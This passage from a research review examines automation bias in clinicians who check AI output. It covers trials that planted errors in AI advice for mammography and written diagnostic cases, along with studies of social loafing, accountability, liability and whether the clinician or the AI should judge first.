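The fourth-year residents probably followed bad advice less often than radiologists with 15 years of practice because their system's errors were easier to spot. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, not images, so anyone who knew the terms could tell that a low risk estimate didn't fit. A radiologist reading a mammogram has to find and interpret the abnormality before noticing that the advice contradicts it. The planted errors were also very large.

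Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, used real mammograms and much smaller errors. They moved 30% of an AI's recommendations by a single category, so that the errors were plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the six radiologists saw an altered recommendation before deciding, they followed it 36.1% of the time. The rate was 41.7% for the two least experienced radiologists and 30.0% for the two most experienced, though these groups are very small. Experience seems to protect clinicians well against errors that contradict what they can plainly see, but much less against plausible ones.

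### Does training protect physicians?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had already completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual reference sources as much as they liked.

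The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the model's unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which version each participant had seen scored each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

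These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors, so the effect on those three was probably about twice as large. If the second group matched the first on the three clean cases, its physicians put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the misleading ones. They caught the errors far more often than the radiologists in the mammography benchmark did, but they had more than twelve minutes per case, could look things up and were free to ignore the model. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers supplied the errors.

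A hospital can't rely on a course like this to make clinician review safe, since physicians who had taken it still did clearly worse with bad advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped at all because, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, it had no untrained group. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, or the same 14 as the trained ones. Researchers would have to assign physicians at random to take the course or not, then give both groups the same flawed recommendations. Qazi and colleagues instead went on to test a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians, again all AI-trained, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

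### Would a colleague's bad advice do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the first trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. Both groups got advice from an AI, and they differed in whether that advice was right. A physician who read the same wrong diagnosis in a referral letter might have done just as badly, in which case the result has little to do with automation.

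Two more groups would settle this. One would see the same flawed recommendations attributed to a senior colleague, and the other would see no recommendations. The difference between these two groups would measure the harm from wrong advice in general. Any difference between the colleague group and the AI group would measure the added effect of the advice coming from an AI.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, used chest X-rays to compare how physicians respond to advice attributed to an AI and to a colleague. 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians each diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

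Inaccurate advice greatly reduced diagnostic accuracy, with no significant difference between advice labelled as an AI's and advice labelled as a colleague's. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as an AI's, but this made no detectable difference to their diagnoses. A survey in which doctors say they don't trust AI is therefore weak evidence that they will catch its errors.

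The label may matter in other conditions. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes a later experiment with the same materials, in which all the advice was correct. Physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. People's opinion of AI has probably also changed since 2021, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with a language model.

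Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably largely right about the cause. The harm to patients is the same whatever the cause, and an AI can do it more often. As Gaube and colleagues note, doctors typically ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves, whereas a system can show them its answer before they have formed a view. The objection matters more for the remedy. If doctors tend to build on whichever diagnosis they see first, a course on the particular failings of language models won't do much to change that.

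### Drafted messages

Clinicians also review AI output outside diagnosis, perhaps less carefully. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated a patient message inbox in which primary care doctors received AI-drafted replies, some with errors. The doctors sent some of the faulty drafts unedited. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average. Raj Ratwani gives a similar figure, 25% of physicians catching an error, which may come from the same work.

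A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion still has to choose a category, and a physician who gets a flawed recommendation still has to write down a diagnosis, but a doctor with a finished draft can send it without deciding anything. Epocrates notes that drafts can reduce doctors' mental burden, which is why clinics want them, but they also spare doctors some of the thinking that would have exposed the error.

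### From the laboratory to the clinic

These percentages are unreliable as estimates of what happens to patients, partly because the systems in the experiments were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. They were wrong in 30% of the test cases in the mammography benchmark, half of the cases that the second group saw in the Pakistani trial, and 28 of the 60 cases that the NHS readers saw. Experimenters need many errors because they have few participants.

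A high error rate in a study probably makes clinicians look better at catching errors than they are, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But patients would be much safer with a more accurate product, even if its users missed a larger share of its errors. In the benchmark, the system erred in 30% of cases and the least experienced radiologists missed 80% of those errors, which left about 240 wrong ratings per 1,000 mammograms. If a real product erred in 1% of cases and its users missed 90% of those errors, nine wrong ratings per 1,000 would remain.

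The planted errors may also differ from real ones. An experimenter can plant an error in a case that any competent clinician would get right alone, whereas a real system may fail on the same faint or confusing images that people find hard. If so, the experiments again overestimate how well reviewers catch errors.

Written cases and test images leave out the patient, so for most diagnoses they probably exaggerate clinicians' errors. A doctor with a real patient can examine her again, look up last year's scan, order a blood test or see whether the treatment works. But a written case also makes the task easier, because the relevant facts are on one page and nobody interrupts the reader. A quiet simulation could well underestimate errors in tasks that end with a click, such as approving a message, because there may be no later step to catch a mistake.

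Finally, no patient suffers if a participant in an experiment copies a wrong answer, so participants may try less hard than they would at work, which would exaggerate how often clinicians follow bad advice. Knowing that they are being tested might make them more careful, but I would not expect a few hours of extra care to outweigh the absence of real patients.

Evidence from real screening suggests that clinicians sometimes give a system too little weight. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which involved about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, an AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled only 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes concern that radiologists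 agreed too readily with some of the AI's false flags and too rarely with its correct ones.

Higher stakes don't always make clinicians more independent of AI. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, wrong AI results misled radiologists less when the researchers said the results would be deleted than when they said the results would stay in the patient's file. Hospitals generally have good reasons to keep these records, but if a radiologist wrongly overrules a flag on file, the file contains evidence against her.

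## How do responsibility, incentives and colleagues affect the effort of checking?

A radiologist who can find a cancer on a scan the AI has cleared still has to make the effort to look for it. How hard she looks depends partly on who else has checked the scan, what she gains by finding something, and who gets blamed if she misses it. A hospital can change these conditions more easily than it can change people's attention spans.

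### When a machine has already looked

Social loafing is making less effort on a task because someone or something else shares it. People pull a rope less hard and clap more quietly in a group than alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) lists the conditions that make it worse: nobody can tell who contributed what, the task seems unimportant, the partner performs well, or one person's work duplicates another's. A related idea is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less answerable for an outcome because others could also have prevented it. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment with 32 brainstorming teams in which this feeling helped explain why people loafed more in larger and more scattered teams.

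Clinician review meets several of these conditions. The AI performs well, the clinician repeats work the AI has already done, and her signature looks the same whether or not she read the draft.

Cymek and colleagues tested whether people make less effort when their partner is a machine. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Twenty-two students worked alone, while the other 20 believed that an industrial robot arm had already inspected each board and marked the defects in red. Every image was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a student looked at and for how long. Every defect was marked on the first 240 boards, but five were left unmarked on the last 80.

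Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while those working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, took about the same time, and said afterwards that they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students working after the robot kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it showed. If so, a hospital would not detect this problem by logging how long each scan stays on a radiologist's screen.

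The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests. That value appears to come from a one-sided test, which the researchers can defend because they predicted the direction in advance, but a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Social loafing is also only one possible cause. Before the first omission, the robot's partners had gone through 240 boards without a single unmarked defect, while the other students had been finding defects throughout. The partners may have missed more because unmarked defects had become rare, or because they had come to trust the robot. To help separate these explanations, the experimenters could show a third group the same marks but tell them that the marks came from an old repair log and that nobody had yet inspected the boards.

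### Double checks between people

Hospitals used double checks long before they had AI, and these are the closest clinical comparison. If two people each catch 70% of problems and work independently, the second catches 70% of what the first missed, so together they catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%. If the second person relaxes and catches only half of what the first missed, the total falls to 85%.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews studies of double-checking in medicine. In interviews about double-checking the doses of medicines, staff described feeling less responsible, skipping the check when short of time, and deferring to a senior colleague. In some mammography studies, two radiologists reading the same images found more cancers than one. Another study found no difference, and in another, two readers found more cancers but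 raised too many false alarms for the extra detections to be worthwhile. None of the mammography studies measured effort, so they can't show whether the mixed results arose because radiologists tried less hard when a colleague was also checking.

In one laboratory study, people proofread a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer had been very reliable, but not when the first reviewer had been careless. In a simulated chemical plant, people greatly reduced their own checking when they could see a reliable partner's quality ratings, but not when the ratings were hidden. Those who checked less did not put the effort they saved into their other task, so the reduction is hard to explain as a sensible shift of attention to more urgent work.

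Cymek then ran two experiments with images that simulated mammograms. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. People in teams searched longer and found more targets than people working alone, but they raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the marks were visible. Second inspectors searched for less time than first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. So a shorter check is not always worse, at least when the first inspector is an ordinary person who makes frequent mistakes.

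A clinician who sees an AI's marks is like that second inspector, but the AI is likely to be more reliable, and in the proofreading study greater reliability led people to relax. Even a relaxed check may be well worth having. Suppose an AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, and radiologists catch those at the same rates as the students caught unmarked defects. Fully engaged radiologists would leave about 15 cancers undetected, and radiologists who relaxed because of the AI would leave 34, compared with 100 if there were no review. The real gain from review is probably smaller, since the cancers an AI misses are often hard for people to see too.

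### Does a better AI make people try less?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models checking as an effort that people make only when it seems worth it. In a simplified version of his model, a recruiter can accept the AI's answer, which is wrong with probability e, or put in effort C to work out the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1, accepting is worth 1 − e on average and checking is worth 1 − C, so the recruiter checks only when e is greater than C.

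Suppose C is 0.1. An AI that is wrong 20% of the time always gets checked, and every final decision is correct. If the firm replaces it with a more accurate AI that is wrong 5% of the time, nobody checks, and the share of wrong final decisions rises from zero to 5%.

This result assumes that a check always finds the right answer. If checking catches only 60% of errors, it is still worth doing with the weaker AI, but 8% of decisions remain wrong, which is more than with the better AI. Doctors' checks are much closer to this case than to perfect checking.

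Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics for a software job. The applications came from an international skills survey, so he knew the applicants' real scores. He randomly assigned the recruiters to one of three AI tools or to none, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The recruiters earned an hourly wage plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table gives the estimates for the last 32 applications, after the recruiters had practised.

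| Help given | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 |
| AI right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 |
| AI right more than 99% of the time | 84.8% | 19 |

The experiment is only weak evidence for the claim it is famous for, that a better AI makes people careless. The one-point difference between the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer, but still borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06), on a ten-point score that also counted how confident the recruiters were. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application, while those with the 85% AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so it would be more accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work harder.

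Recruiters with the 85% AI would have scored about 85% by accepting every recommendation. They scored 74%, so they lost more by overruling good advice than they gained by correcting bad advice. People who could have copied a nearly perfect AI lost about 15 points in the same way. Dell'Acqua's estimates put recruiters with the good AI slightly ahead of recruiters with none, although Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular retelling in which they did worse.

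The recruiter experiment used simple predictors that predate today's language models, and nobody's health depended on the answers. A clinical version would randomly assign radiologists to tools of different accuracy, tell them which tool they had, and record both their effort and their errors. Until someone runs that study, the recruiter experiment is not a good reason for a hospital to buy a less accurate tool.

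### Accountability for what?

If people check less because they feel the machine is responsible, making them accountable might restore the effort. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a flight simulation in which 80 students steered while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both omission and commission. But they answered that question after the task, when students who had made errors had a motive to say the aid was responsible.

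Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with students. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation errors. Making them answer for other things, such as how fast they responded, did not reduce these errors. Someone who has to justify her speed has no extra reason to look at a second gauge, and has some reason to skip it because looking takes time.

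Another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students tell friend from enemy in simulated combat, using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The accountability that the researchers imposed made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful people may be more inclined both to check and to feel accountable.

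Telling students in a laboratory that someone will ask about their decisions changes a lot, because they otherwise have almost nothing at stake. It makes less difference to pilots, who already answer for everyone on board. Doctors are more like the pilots, so another form stating that the doctor is responsible will probably not make them check more.

Accountability can also amplify biases, although a review by Hall (2015) notes that it has reduced them in some studies. One reason for the harm is that people who expect to justify a decision may choose whatever their audience would approve of. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, raise this possibility for managers, who may rely on an algorithm because they think the people they report to will value its advice. A doctor who thinks a lawyer might read the notes could rely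 on an algorithm for the same reason.

### Blame after a disagreement

Doctors have good reason to worry about being held liable when they use AI. Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025), in a viewpoint for *JAMA Health Forum*, argue that health systems place an almost "superhuman" burden on physicians, who must rely on AI to reduce errors and also know exactly when not to. In the research behind their argument, summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, people consistently see the physician as more liable for a bad outcome involving AI than the hospital, the vendor or the regulator. Myers reports that doctors complain that a tool is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and they don't know when or why.

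The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. A doctor who signs 200 drafted notes a week may have no realistic chance of catching the dangerous one, even though her signature makes her answerable for it.

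The fear of blame has its strongest effect when the doctor and the AI openly disagree. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. Suppose a cautious doctor expects one unit of blame for wrongly following an AI and two for wrongly overriding it. If she thinks the chance that the AI is wrong about a patient is p, her expected blame is p if she follows it and 2(1 − p) if she overrides it, so overriding is safer for her only when p is more than two thirds. At 60%, she thinks the AI is probably wrong but still has a reason to follow it.

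When overriding the AI takes extra work, clinicians need an even stronger reason to do it. The endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule would have to justify an override in writing, but could agree with a click and a referral.

Fear of blame can also make doctors override the AI. Patients are more likely to sue over a cancer that nobody looked for than over a biopsy that finds nothing. A doctor may therefore order a scan even when the AI has correctly cleared the patient, because no one will criticise her for being thorough. Fear of liability thus tends to make doctors accept an AI's alarms and reject its reassurance, both of which lead to more tests. A hospital that looked only at how often its doctors override the AI might mistake overrides made out of fear for healthy scepticism.

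The threat of liability may affect what a doctor does once she has spotted an error, but it gives her little day-to-day reason to look for one. If one drafted letter in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, a doctor who never checks can go for months without any consequence, and any lawsuit would arrive years later.

### Colleagues, targets and dull work

Doctors also care what other doctors think of them. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to rate a hypothetical physician, and they rated the physician's clinical skill lower if the physician relied on generative AI. Presenting the AI as a way to verify the physician's own judgement reduced this effect but did not remove it. Concern about colleagues' opinions could encourage doctors to overrule a system to look independent, or to keep quiet about using it. Doctors who keep quiet also lose the chance to hear from colleagues that the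 tool got similar cases wrong.

Productivity targets discourage checking. Suppose a family doctor has 60 drafted replies a day and a proper check takes one minute each. Checking them all takes an hour, in which she might have seen several more patients. If the clinic pays or ranks its doctors by patients seen, checking can lower her pay or rank, while most of the benefit goes to patients who avoid a wrong dose. In Dell'Acqua's terms, the target raises C without making the AI more accurate. The recruiters in his experiment instead received an hour's pay however fast they worked, plus a bonus for accuracy. The experiment did not vary the pay, so it can't show how much of their effort was due to the bonus.

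Many doctors would probably also say that reviewing is less satisfying than doing the work themselves. Theories of social loafing predict this, because people whose work duplicates someone else's can see that it usually adds nothing. Doctors can be pleased with a good diagnosis, but they have less reason to be pleased with a careful check that leaves a correct draft unchanged. The circuit-board experiment gives this idea little support, since students checking the robot's work said they tried as hard as the others. However, the experiment lasted only ninety minutes, so it is a poor guide to effort after months of proofreading letters, and people who have lost interest may not notice or admit it.

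### Changes a hospital could make

Instructions and reminders are the easiest remedies to introduce, and the same NASA report describes a direct test of them. In this test, 144 students used the flight simulation, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's directions, some were told that they must, and some were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every direction.

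The order to verify made no significant difference to either kind of error, nor did the on-screen reminder or the second person. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.8 out of six with the ordinary instructions to 2.6, but had no effect on omission errors. The second person also had arithmetic to do and could not press the response buttons, which made it hard for teamwork to help. But the experiment tested the order and the reminder fairly, and both closely resemble a policy that tells doctors to review every AI output before signing.

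Under named ownership, one identified clinician would answer for a particular judgement, such as whether a dose is right, instead of several people sharing responsibility for a whole document. This should reduce diffusion of responsibility. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision-support software can weaken its users' sense of moral responsibility. Asking clinicians "Is this dose right for this patient?" might weaken it less than asking them to approve a page. The student experiments suggest tying ownership to accuracy, not to speed or the number of items cleared. No trial described here has tested named ownership with clinicians using AI, and the pilots' results are a reason not to expect too much. If the named clinician gets no more time or authority, naming her may only make her easier to blame.

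Hospitals could also make accepting and overriding equally easy. If the software requires a written reason for an override, it could require an equally short one for acceptance, or drop the requirement for both. In the blame calculation, this would remove the part of the threshold due to paperwork, but not the part due to fear of a lawsuit. This change is also untested. Writing reasons for acceptance would take time, and busy doctors might soon paste the same phrase into every box, so dropping the requirement for routine overrides looks like the better first trial.

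Patil and colleagues want organisations to take on more of the work. They propose checklists for judging AI output, simulation training in which mistakes hurt nobody, and records of patients' outcomes that show doctors where a tool tends to be right or wrong. The records seem the most promising way to encourage checking, because doctors could see that some of their checks had mattered. A doctor who overrides a tool could also cite the records in her defence, rather than relying on instinct.

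Protected time means counting review as part of the job, with minutes set aside for it and a lower target for patients seen. It most directly addresses the family doctor's missing hour, but it reduces the time the AI was supposed to save. It is also untested, and the recruiters' results suggest that time alone may not be enough. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% longer on each application than those with no AI, but got only about three more decisions right in every 100. Researchers testing protected time should therefore plant known errors and count how many the doctors catch, because doctors given an extra hour will almost certainly say they checked more carefully, whether or not they did.

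## Should the clinician or the machine judge first?

Extra time for checking helps most when the clinician has her own opinion to compare with the machine's. Whether she has one depends partly on when the software shows its answer. It can do so before she sees the patient, during the visit, after she has decided, or only when her decision looks wrong.

### One patient, four workflows

Suppose a woman of 52 sees her family doctor after two days of cough, breathlessness and a sharp pain when she breathes in. She has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can be fatal and is easy to mistake for pneumonia. One of her calves is swollen, which suggests the clot came from that leg, but she thinks she has strained a muscle and doesn't mention the swelling.

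When the AI judges first, the doctor opens the record and finds a list of likely diagnoses, based on a form the patient filled in at home. Pneumonia is at the top. The doctor listens to the chest, hears a faint crackle and prescribes antibiotics. She never asks about the legs, because she was looking for signs of pneumonia and found one. This workflow makes anchoring more likely, as when the pathologists' estimates of tumour cells shifted towards the AI's figures.

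When the AI works alongside the doctor, it transcribes the conversation with the patient and updates its list of possible diagnoses as they talk. After a minute, it lists pneumonia and prompts the doctor to ask about fever. The patient has felt hot, so pneumonia moves further ahead. Anchoring is again the danger, and it can reinforce itself because the suggestion shapes the doctor's questions and the answers then support the suggestion. But a prompt to ask about leg swelling would also come during the conversation, when the doctor could still easily act on it.

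If the clinician judges first, a doctor might examine a patient, write down pneumonia and only then see the AI's list of possible diagnoses, with pulmonary embolism at the top. By then she has told the patient that it's an infection. She may assume the AI routinely lists pulmonary embolism as a precaution, and dismiss it.

Safety-net software compares the doctor's diagnosis and prescription with the record and alerts her only if they look wrong. Nobody has recorded the swollen calf, so the plan looks reasonable and no alert appears. If the doctor takes the lack of an alert as agreement, she makes an omission error. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that clinicians must not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a diagnosis is absent, but this is hard advice to follow when the software has been right for months.

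Asking the doctor to decide first leaves a record of her unaided judgement, whatever its effect on her thinking. A hospital can then count how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's list. If she sees the list first, nobody can tell afterwards what she would have decided alone.

### Making people commit to an answer

Requiring clinicians to make a judgement before they see the AI's is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means making users think before they accept an output. Its use with AI goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), which tested making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least.

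The participants were not clinicians, and an unpopular design is likely to fare worse in a clinic than in an experiment. A doctor who must type a diagnosis before she can see the AI's may soon start typing "unclear" to get past the step. In later trials, doctors did commit to an answer first, but mostly with an AI that was usually right, so the results are better evidence of what doctors gain from good advice than of whether committing first protects them from bad advice.

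### AI first against AI second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers. The system could also generate a table that compared the two opinions and criticised each diagnosis.

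Physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%. The AI-second group had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's output, and the model alone averaged 87%.

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first). The trial could reliably detect only a difference of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (interval 1.1 to 16).

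That looks like a reason to show the AI's answer first. But the model was much better than the physicians were without it, and the researchers planted no errors, so anything that made physicians follow the model would tend to raise their scores, including anchoring. An invented example shows how the result could reverse with a weaker system. Suppose doctors who see the AI's answer first are right in 90% of cases when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, while doctors who see it second are right in 86% and 55%. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the two orders do equally well when

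90a + 40(1 − a) = 86a + 55(1 − a)

which gives a = 15/19, or about 79%. With a more accurate AI, showing its answer first gives the better average, even though doctors catch fewer of its errors that way. A hospital that wants the highest average score and one that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes might therefore reasonably choose different orders.

The AI-second order did not prevent all harm. After physicians saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases but fell in 12. This order also took longer, averaging 688 seconds a case compared with 631. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add more than half an hour to a day of 25 patients.

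Everett and colleagues also found that the model's second opinion often repeated the physician's own diagnoses. Physicians in the AI-second group pasted in their answers along with the case, and the researchers had told the model to disregard those answers when forming its list. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases but only 3% of the AI-first cases. If the family doctor typed "pneumonia" and the model then listed pneumonia, she would mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

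The researchers added this small analysis afterwards, and the 3% is odd. Physicians who had just read the model's five diagnoses nearly always wrote down at least one that wasn't among them, which is hard to reconcile with strong anchoring. But the software should be able to prevent the echo easily, by sending the case to the model without the doctor's answer and showing her the result only after she has committed to an answer.

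The trial's results are somewhat reassuring about the drawback that Buçinca and colleagues reported. In the AI-first group, 96% of physicians enjoyed using the system, as did 98% in the AI-second group. However, they had volunteered for a study of AI, and each tried only one order, so they couldn't say which they preferred.

The researchers credit the gain in accuracy to the collaborative design, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. That may be right, but about 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so some of the gain may have come from greater experience with generative AI.

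### Do doctors dismiss a second opinion?

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that physicians often changed their answers after consulting GPT-4, even though committing to an answer first might have made them resist advice. Fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. The actor was a white man for half of them and a Black woman for the rest. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they either read advice from GPT-4 or questioned the model themselves, and could then revise. Their scores rose from 47% to 65% with the man and from 63% to 80% with the woman.

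Many of the gains came from the first question, on how urgently to treat the patient. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the correct answer, full-dose aspirin and referral to an emergency department. Another 62% chose low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days. When the researchers put the same case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test too. If the physicians had received that advice, it would have confirmed their most common mistake, and answering first would not have helped them.

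The experiment used a single case, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI. Some physicians might have corrected themselves if they had just been asked whether they were sure. So the 18-point gains are probably an upper estimate of the effect of the advice itself.

Correct advice does not always change the decision. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested emergency physicians on chest X-rays, some showing a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a simulation where the AI was always correct. After the AI's alert, physicians still did not order a CT scan for about one third of the subtle cases they had missed. Some may have accepted the diagnosis but thought a scan unnecessary, so this is only a rough measure of how often they dismissed the alert.

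### Suggestions during the visit

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested AI alongside the doctor. Thirteen family doctors in Spain each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose answers were generated by a language model. The researchers deliberately chose 40 difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, the doctor could see the AI's running list of diagnoses and suggested questions. In the other 120, the AI produced a list in the background, but the doctor couldn't see it or look anything up.

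Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, these included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with visible AI and 62.3% without. Consultations with AI lasted about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer.

Hiding the AI's list in some consultations allowed a fairer measure of over-reliance than many experiments provide. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's leading suggestion, when that suggestion was wrong, in 29 of 51 consultations where it was visible and 19 of 47 where it was hidden (55.8% and 38.8% after adjustment). A doctor and an AI given the same misleading story often make the same mistake, so roughly two thirds of the matching errors made when the suggestion was visible would probably have happened anyway.

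The remaining 17 points are weak evidence of over-reliance, since the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8. The AI may also have been wrong about different kinds of cases in the two conditions, because visible suggestions change what the doctor asks and so what the patient reveals. Still, a 17-point effect would be unsurprising given the experiments with wrong advice on mammograms and written cases.

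AI helped most in the hardest quarter of cases, where it raised accuracy by about 44 points, but it lowered accuracy by about eight points in the easiest quarter. This suggests that doctors might do better if they saw its suggestions only in difficult cases. But the researchers classed a case as hard if doctors without AI had done badly on it in the same experiment. If those doctors did badly on a case by chance, it would look both harder and more improved by AI. Some of the authors also worked for Medsys AI, which makes the tool. Only a trial with real patients could show whether the extra diagnoses lead to better care.

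### A safety net in German breast screening

With a safety net, the clinician still judges first but sees few of the AI's second opinions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this approach in screening, PRAIM, which included about 462,000 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and each could choose whether to use AI software for each examination. If a radiologist using the software judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

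The alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist read with the AI software, or fewer than one in 100. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts. After discussion with colleagues, they recalled 541 of the women, 204 of whom had cancer. So at least 9% of the alerts pointed to a cancer, compared with a cancer rate of about 0.6% among all the women screened. The share may be higher, because some of the 1,156 rejected alerts may also have pointed to cancers.

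After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same number of women. This is encouraging, but the radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The other radiologist would have found some of the 204 cancers without the alert. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become dangerous. Several authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

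PRAIM tested a safety net together with an AI-first design, in which the software labelled more than half of the scans "normal" in the radiologist's list before she opened them. So the study can't separate the benefit of the safety net's alerts from the effect of these labels.

### How Penda got its alerts acted on

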